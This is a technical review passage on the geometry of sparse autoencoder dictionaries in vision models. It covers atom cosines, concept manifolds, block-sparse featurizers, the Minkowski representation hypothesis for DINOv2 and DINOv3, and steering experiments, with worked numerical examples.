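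If an image of a brown rabbit and an image of a rabbit on grass each contain two equally strong concepts, the shared concept "rabbit" contributes 0.5 to their similarity. Each of the three pairs of different concepts adds half the cosine between its two directions. If all three cosines are 0.1 in one model and −0.1 in another, the similarity is 0.65 in the first model and 0.35 in the second. The similarities differ because the angles in the models' dictionaries differ, even though both models contain the same concepts in the same amounts.

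To test their account, Bangachev and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on many models and compared how each model arranges the same inputs. The sparse codes often agreed better across image and text models than the original embeddings did. Subtracting each model's average embedding and scaling the vectors to length 1 consistently increased the agreement. So the average seems to reflect the model more than the inputs, which is another reason to subtract it before measuring angles.

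They also measured the cosines between dictionary atoms across 30 models, with 16,384 atoms and 128 active per input. The cosines became smaller as the number of dimensions rose, a trend the original embeddings did not show. Random directions also follow this trend, with a typical cosine of 0.044 in 512 dimensions and 0.031 in 1,024, so the trend alone cannot show that the atoms are evenly spread. Showing that would require comparing each dictionary with random vectors of the same dimension, as Fel and colleagues did for DINOv2.

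The theory also assumes much smaller cosines than such dictionaries can have. It requires the largest absolute cosine between atoms to be far below 1/k, where k is the number of active atoms. For 128 active atoms, 1/k is 0.0078. By the Welch bound, 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions must include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035, and lowering that bound even to 0.0078 would take about 8,192 dimensions. The conclusions may still hold approximately, because positive and negative interference partly cancel. But agreement between models about which concepts are present is not evidence that their dictionaries are near-orthogonal or crowded in the same way.

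### Where each finding has support

The table lists the evidence for each finding by model and method. A dash marks a missing result, though someone may have run the test.

| Model and method | Uneven spread of atoms | Opposite pairs | Similar directions within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, archetypal SAE (Fel and colleagues) | yes, compared with random vectors and a Grassmannian frame | examples, but no count | yes, compared with random subsets |
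| DINOv2, ordinary SAE | — | — | — |
| DINOv2, Spatial-SAE | — | — | — |
| DINOv2, iBOT and MAE, probes without a dictionary | does not apply | does not apply | partly: a few directions are enough for scene geometry, depending on model and layer |
| DINOv3, ReLU and TopK SAEs (Zhang and colleagues) | — | — | — |
| CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, BatchTopK SAEs (Papadimitriou and colleagues) | — | — | — |
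| 30 models, TopK SAEs (Bangachev and colleagues) | partly: cosines shrink as dimensions increase | — | — |
| Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs (Sun and colleagues) | — | yes, among dense latents | — |

Opposite pairs have the best support outside the original dictionary, but that support comes from language models and from SAEs with non-negative codes, which split a signed property into two atoms. The probes test the similarity within a task without relying on an SAE, but they measure a different subspace from the one the atoms span. The uneven spread has the least independent support, although checking it in an ordinary DINOv2 SAE would take only the dictionary.

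## Are single directions the right unit?

The dictionaries discussed so far assume that a concept is a single direction, which can only represent how much of the concept is present. Some concepts also vary in kind, such as the orientation of a curve, which takes up about six dimensions in one image network. One alternative tries to account for this with blocks, which are small groups of directions that become active together. Another, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, uses points called archetypes and treats an activation as a sum of weighted averages of them. The evidence for blocks is stronger, but it does not yet show that single directions fail for most concepts.

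### How a curved concept splits into many atoms

Suppose a model represents orientation as a point on a circle of radius 1. Only the angle varies, but the circle fills a plane, so no single direction can represent every orientation. An SAE can still reconstruct the circle from several atoms:

| Atoms in the plane | Active at once | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4, evenly spaced | 1 | 18% |
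| 8, evenly spaced | 1 | 5% |
| 16, evenly spaced | 1 | 1.3% |
| 3, evenly spaced | 2 | 0 |
| 2 at right angles, with signed codes | 2 | 0 |

When only one atom can be active at a time, each atom covers a slice of the circle. Adding atoms reduces the error but cuts the concept into thinner slices, and someone inspecting the atoms one by one would seem to find unrelated detectors for different orientations.

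This splitting can produce the geometry of the DINOv2 dictionary. Eight atoms evenly spaced around a circle form 28 pairs, of which eight have a cosine of 0.71 and four have a cosine of −1, so one circle adds both crowded atoms and antipodal pairs. Splitting can also make dictionaries differ between training runs. Rotating four evenly spaced atoms by 45 degrees gives an equally good dictionary, but no new atom has a cosine above 0.71 with an old one.

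Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call a curved, low-dimensional set of activations a concept manifold. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of atoms spans the manifold and reconstructs every point on it.
- Shattering: different atoms cover separate parts of the manifold, with almost no overlap.
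- Dilution: many atoms cover overlapping parts, and no small group accounts for the whole.

This was tested on artificial activations made by adding points from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. An SAE with 512 atoms captured the shapes best with about four active atoms per input. Fewer active atoms led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a manifold that lies in k dimensions if the reconstruction is accurate, k atoms span those dimensions, and the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 0.33. The DINOv2 dictionary's coherence is close to 1, so the guarantee does not apply.

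Their evidence from a real model comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model in which days, colours, temperatures and years form smooth curves or surfaces. They trained five kinds of SAE on one layer. Reconstructing each shape took many more atoms than the shape has dimensions, which indicates dilution. Most of the SAEs learned some atoms that respond to the last digit of a year and others that carry information about the decade.

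Bhalla and colleagues took the three best atoms for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and compared several ways of grouping them. Cosine similarity between atoms failed to separate the concepts. Two measures based on the codes worked best: how often one atom is active when another is, and the Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of atoms promotes or excludes each other's activity. If this also holds for vision models, we cannot tell from the dictionary D alone which atoms belong to one concept.

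### Selecting blocks instead of atoms

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds the grouping into the extraction method. Its block-sparse featurizers divide the code into blocks of b numbers, which can be negative. The length of a block's code shows how strongly its concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variety of the concept it is. The featurizer keeps the k blocks with the greatest length and sets the others to zero.

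Suppose a token has these codes, with b = 2 and k = 1:

| Block | Code | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | (1.2, −1.6) | 2.0 | kept |
| Colour | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | set to zero |
| Texture | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | set to zero |

The orientation block keeps both numbers, so its angle stays at −53 degrees. A signed SAE that kept the two largest individual codes would keep −1.6 and 1.5 but lose the 1.2, and the angle would change to −90 degrees.

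Fel, Jacobs and colleagues tested three versions. The vanilla version has separate encoder and decoder weights, like an ordinary SAE. The Grassmannian version makes the directions within each block orthogonal and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The group-lasso version shortens every block by a learned amount and removes those that reach zero.

On artificial activations with 128 known components, half of them single directions and half curved, a single block of a block-sparse featurizer reconstructed its component with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for a TopK SAE. The artificial data follow the model that block-sparse featurizers assume, so this shows that the method works when that assumption is true, but doesn't establish whether it is true of DINOv3.

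### How many dimensions does a visual concept have?

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues then trained their featurizers on patch activations from the last layer of DINOv3 Base. To find out how many dimensions each block used, they computed the stable rank of its codes. The average settled between two and four, even when each block had 16 available. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe this as an average over 32,000 concepts and conclude that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional.

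The number of dimensions a block uses depends heavily on the measure. Stable rank stays low when one direction dominates, even if many weaker ones also matter. By entropy-based effective rank, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about 60–66% of their 16 dimensions, or roughly ten, while the group-lasso blocks used only about three.

Neither measure can distinguish one varied concept from several simple ones that share a block. Suppose a block stores "rabbit", "tractor" and "lace" along three perpendicular directions. Each is active equally often and at the same strength, and never with the others. The three points form a triangle, so the block's covariance has a stable rank of 2, which is within the reported range. Large blocks may encourage this, because a block can hold more concepts without increasing the number of active blocks. Training the featurizer on artificial data made only of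 single directions would show how high the stable rank rises without any multidimensional concepts.

### Do blocks describe DINOv3 better than single directions?

Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so accuracy alone cannot show which size is best. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues instead estimated how many bits it would take to transmit an activation, counting the list of active blocks, the codes, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

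Blocks can make the list of active units much shorter. Specifying which 8 of 8,192 blocks are active takes about 89 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same directions would need a list of 24 active atoms out of 24,576, which takes about 271 bits. This calculation treats every combination of atoms as equally likely. If certain atoms usually occur together, a better encoding of the SAE's list would narrow the gap.

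With an allowed error of 20% of the variance, the description using Grassmannian blocks was shortest when each block had two to four dimensions. Classification and segmentation probes still worked almost normally at about that level of error, but depth estimation needed an error of about 10% or less to keep 95% of its accuracy.

However, each comparison gave the SAE as many atoms as the block featurizer had blocks. With three dimensions per block, the block featurizer had three times as many directions and active codes as the SAE. The total accounts for these extra numbers, but a comparison with a wider SAE that has more active atoms would be more direct.

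Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than SAE atoms did. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues measured the F1 score of the best single concept for each class, and blocks scored higher at every sparsity level. But for each class, the researchers also trained a classifier to find the best direction within the block, which can't be done with a single atom.

In a test with known lighting, twelve three-dimensional models, such as a rabbit and a teapot, were rendered as the sun moved. Across all twelve, one block tracked the brightness of the scene and another tracked the amount of shadow. This is good evidence that the blocks respond to lighting rather than to particular objects. But the block's length, which is used to measure brightness, is a single number, so this test does not show that lighting needs more than one dimension.

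### Curve orientation in InceptionV1

The most detailed example of a multidimensional concept comes from the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each of these neurons responds to a narrow range of orientations. SAE atoms fill most of the gaps between these ranges, but each atom also responds to a narrow range. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found one Grassmannian block that was active for every orientation.

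They passed images of curves through the network, rotating them through 360 degrees, and split the block's response into harmonics. A harmonic is a component that repeats a whole number of times during one full turn:

| Harmonic | Repeats every | Share of the block's variance | Share with noise in place of the higher harmonics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 180° | 18.3% | 0.04% |
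| 3 | 120° | 12.0% | 0.04% |

The last column is a control in which the researchers replaced everything except the first harmonic with random noise of equal strength. Almost nothing then remained in the second and third harmonics, so the block does not create them. These harmonics were even stronger in the network's original response, at 25.9% and 16.8%. The second harmonic accounts for some neurons responding equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

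Each harmonic takes up a plane, so the first three need about six dimensions. If the planes are at right angles and each has equal variance in both directions, the stable rank is only about 2.3. The "two to four" figure for DINOv3 could therefore include concepts that occupy considerably more dimensions.

The harmonics also explain how one direction can detect a narrow range of orientations. With only the first harmonic, the dot product between the 0-degree and 45-degree points is 71% of its maximum. With the three measured harmonics, it is about 37%. Conversely, neurons that each respond to a narrow range automatically produce higher harmonics. The narrow detectors and the harmonics therefore describe the same activations, so it isn't a mistake to describe them with detectors even though the block exists.

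### The case for keeping single directions

A set of single directions can preserve a curved shape. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, though it may spread that geometry over many atoms. Researchers can group the atoms afterwards, for example with the Ising model, which did this for several concepts in Llama. Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping unreliable because some atoms respond to a mixture of concepts, but it doesn't require a new kind of featurizer.

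In DINOv3, blocks also improved reconstruction less as the dictionary grew. For the vanilla version, blocks of one, two or three dimensions gave the shortest description, depending on the settings. A one-dimensional block is a single direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues say that the differences near the best block size were small and that no exact size is reliable.

Single directions also match how networks use their activations. Each neuron in the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with its weights, as a linear probe does. Even if orientation forms a closed curve, a later neuron may depend only on the direction for one orientation. A direction can therefore be the right unit for a readout even when a block better describes the concept's full range of values.

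In a block dictionary, every block has the same number of dimensions, although concepts may differ in dimension. The individual directions in a block also have no fixed meaning, because rotating them and adjusting the codes to match gives exactly the same reconstruction. A histogram of cosines between all atoms would therefore be uninformative, and researchers would have to compare whole blocks by their principal angles. Fel, Kowal and Byun doubt that block sparsity is right everywhere and expect other kinds of models to need other featurizers.

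### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

In their study of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues propose a different refinement of the linear representation hypothesis. They divide a set of archetypes into groups called tiles. An activation uses a few tiles, takes a weighted average of the archetypes in each, and adds the results:

a = sum over active tiles i of (sum over archetypes j in tile i of wᵢⱼpᵢⱼ).

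Here pᵢⱼ is an archetype and wᵢⱼ is its weight. The weights are never negative and sum to 1 within each active tile. This differs from an archetypal SAE, in which the atoms are averages of activations.

The possible averages within one tile fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. The Minkowski sum of two shapes is the set of all points you can get by adding a point in one to a point in the other. Fel and colleagues connect this geometry to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory that concepts are convex regions, so anything between two members of a category also belongs to it.

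Suppose a triangle of animal archetypes has its corners at rabbit (1, 0), fox (4, 0) and cat (1, 3). A segment for lighting runs from shade (0, 0) to sun (2, 2). An activation that is half rabbit and half fox, and three quarters of the way to full sun, is

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 0) + 0.75 × (2, 2) = (4, 1.5).

Adding each animal to each lighting condition gives six points:

| Animal | In shade | In sun |
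|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Fox | (4, 0) | (6, 2) |
| Cat | (1, 3) | (3, 5) |

The Minkowski sum is a pentagon with five of these points as its corners. The rabbit in the sun, at (3, 2), lies inside it. An equal mixture of rabbit, fox and cat in half-light also has the activation (3, 2), so a readout would give the same output for both. With more dimensions, the triangle and the segment could lie in separate dimensions, which would remove this ambiguity.

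### What attention does and does not explain

Fel and colleagues derive such sums from multi-head attention. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, one from each token,

y = α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ,

where a function called softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The output therefore lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. The model multiplies each head's output by a matrix, which turns one convex hull into another, and adds the results from all the heads. The output of the attention step is therefore always a point in a Minkowski sum.

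This derivation leaves out much of what produces a DINOv2 activation. It covers neither the residual connection in each layer, which adds the token's previous activation, nor the feedforward step (MLP), which transforms the result non-linearly. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that LayerNorm does not preserve weighted averages in general, because its scaling depends on the token.

The value vectors also change with each image, so the attention outputs for a rabbit photograph and a car photograph lie in different polytopes. The hypothesis requires archetypes that stay the same across images, which attention alone does not supply. It also requires that only a few tiles be active, whereas every head contributes to every token.

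Fel and colleagues also show that attention can reach every point in the sum if a head can produce any pattern of weights. DINOv2 Base does not meet this condition because each head's queries have 64 numbers, too few to set the weights of 261 tokens independently. Its outputs therefore lie within the sum but do not necessarily fill it.

They also suggest that DINOv2's training favours mixtures of archetypes, because it compares tokens with 128,000 learned prototypes. But an additional small network transforms the tokens before this comparison, which produces a probability for each prototype. A token can have high probabilities for two prototypes without being a weighted average of them.

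### Testing the evidence from DINOv2

Fel and colleagues' first evidence comes from the arrangement of tokens within one image. They applied PCA to each image's patch tokens and coloured the patches by the three strongest components. The colours changed smoothly within objects and often shifted at their edges. A few components accounted for much of the variance. To check whether position caused this pattern, they removed the positional subspace, and the maps stayed smooth and followed the objects.

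This rules out position information that can be read out linearly as the only cause, but it is not specific evidence for convexity. Neighbouring patches often show the same surface, so almost any useful representation would change smoothly across them. A circle, a block or a few ordinary concept directions could produce the same maps.

In another experiment, straight lines between tokens soon moved away from the real activations, while paths through a network of nearest neighbours stayed close to them. Fel and colleagues interpret these paths as movement along the faces of polytopes. But a nearest-neighbour path consists of short steps between real tokens, so it stays close to the data whatever their shape.

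The behaviour of the straight lines is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the hypothesis. A Minkowski sum of convex polytopes is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. In the example, the point halfway between a rabbit in shade and a cat in sun is (2, 2.5), which lies in the pentagon. One possible reply is that the whole set of activations need not be convex if different tokens use different tiles. Another is that, in many dimensions, a point can lie well inside a convex set and still be far from any sampled token.

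Fel and colleagues also used archetypal analysis to rebuild each image's tokens from a few archetypes. Ten archetypes per image gave a lower error than an SAE. They find this striking because archetypal analysis can only use weighted averages of the archetypes, which gives it less freedom than an SAE.

However, PCA must do at least as well. Weighted averages of ten points can fill at most nine dimensions, just as averages of three points can fill only a triangle in a plane. After subtracting the average, PCA with nine components finds the flat nine-dimensional region with the smallest possible squared error, and it can use any point in that region. For the same tokens,

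error of PCA with 9 components ≤ error of archetypal analysis with 10 archetypes.

The success of ten archetypes therefore shows that an image's tokens lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, but not that they form a polytope. The comparison also favours the archetypes, because researchers choose a new set for each image, while an SAE normally uses one dictionary for all images.

The difference between the two errors would be more informative. If tokens fill a triangle, three archetypes reconstruct them as well as two principal components do. If they fill a disc, two components are still exact, but the largest triangle inside the disc covers only 41% of its area. A small difference would be evidence for a shape with few corners, but it would support only a single polytope per image, not a sum of several.

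Finally, Fel and colleagues sorted the archetypes into clusters and found groups that were active together, as one would expect from tiles. Sorting can make groups appear even in random data, so this result needs to be compared with shuffled weights. Fel and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary and compatible with other geometries.

### One shape, many decompositions

Even if activations form a Minkowski sum, their shape does not determine its parts. Consider the hexagon with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). At least two sets of parts produce it:

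| Parts | Corners of each part | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | two properties with three archetypes each |
| Three segments | (0, 0), (1, 0); (0, −1), (0, 0); and (0, 0), (−1, 1) | three properties with two archetypes each |

We could not tell which interpretation is right from activations in this hexagon, however many we collected. Knowing how often each point occurs might help, but only with further assumptions about how the properties vary.

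The archetypes' directions are not fixed either. Adding (1, 1) to every corner of one triangle and subtracting it from every corner of the other leaves the hexagon unchanged but changes the cosines between archetypes, so those cosines have no meaning until researchers choose a centre for each tile. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and activations from earlier layers to identify the parts, since these contain information the final activations lack.

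### Steering

Steering changes an activation to alter what the model does. To steer with a single direction, researchers add a multiple of it to the activation. If the direction is the right unit, the concept's linear readout rises with every addition. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, the activation should instead approach an archetype, reach it, and then move away as researchers add more of the direction.

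In the earlier pentagon, pushing a rabbit in shade towards "fox" gives:

| Push along (1, 0) | Activation | Dot product with (1, 0) | Distance from fox | Inside the pentagon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 1.5 | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| 3 | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | (7, 0) | 7 | 3 | no |

Up to a push of 3, both readings improve. Beyond that, the dot product still rises, but the activation moves away from "fox". Fel and colleagues suggest this could explain why strong steering often stops working or has the reverse effect. But any very large push moves an activation outside its normal range, so failure at high strength is not evidence for archetypes over directions.

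A better test is to compare tokens with different starting points. If the Minkowski hypothesis is right, the best push should be smaller for tokens that already contain more of the concept. For example, a token already halfway between rabbit and fox needs a push of only 1.5 to reach the archetype.

Researchers can use a block to change the variety of a concept while keeping the concept itself. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues tried this on SDXL, a text-to-image model. They prompted it for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen point during four generation steps. Different points produced pretzels with different twists and braids. Similar experiments varied hats and cups of coffee. They chose points the block had reached, or points on a grid fitted to them, which kept the changes within the range the model normally uses. These examples show that the block affects the image. Comparing image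 quality and the range of variation with those from an equally large group of SAE atoms would show whether blocks give better control.

Midpoints could help distinguish curved manifolds from polytopes. If orientations lie on a circle, the midpoint between two opposite points is the centre, which represents no orientation. In a polytope, the midpoint between two archetypes is a mixture of the two. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations between the averages for different days and found that the model's predictions changed smoothly. Moving DINOv2's activations along straight and curved paths in the same way, and reading the results with a probe, would show which concepts allow mixtures.

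### Opposite pairs and shared task subspaces

All three units can account for opposite pairs and for the similarity of a task's concepts:

| Unit | Opposite pairs | Similar concepts within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction | two signs of one property, or two unrelated concepts on one line | needs another cause, such as uneven variance or the selection of atoms |
| Block | opposite points on one manifold, which an SAE splits into separate atoms | the task relies on a few blocks, and many SAE atoms cover each one |
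| Archetypes | the two ends of a segment, after subtracting its midpoint | the task relies on a few tiles, each with few dimensions |

If the n archetypes in a tile are equally distant from one another, subtracting their average gives pairwise cosines of −1/(n − 1). This is −1 for two archetypes and −0.5 for three, so exactly opposite pairs would usually come from tiles with two archetypes.

By the same calculation, the archetypes in such a tile have negative cosines with one another. This is hard to reconcile with task subspaces, because Fel and colleagues found that the top concepts for each task were more aligned than random ones. Several SAE atoms near each archetype, or a shared component that remains after centring, could produce positive cosines. But an SAE that splits a manifold into narrow slices also produces close neighbours, so this alignment does not favour archetypes over blocks.
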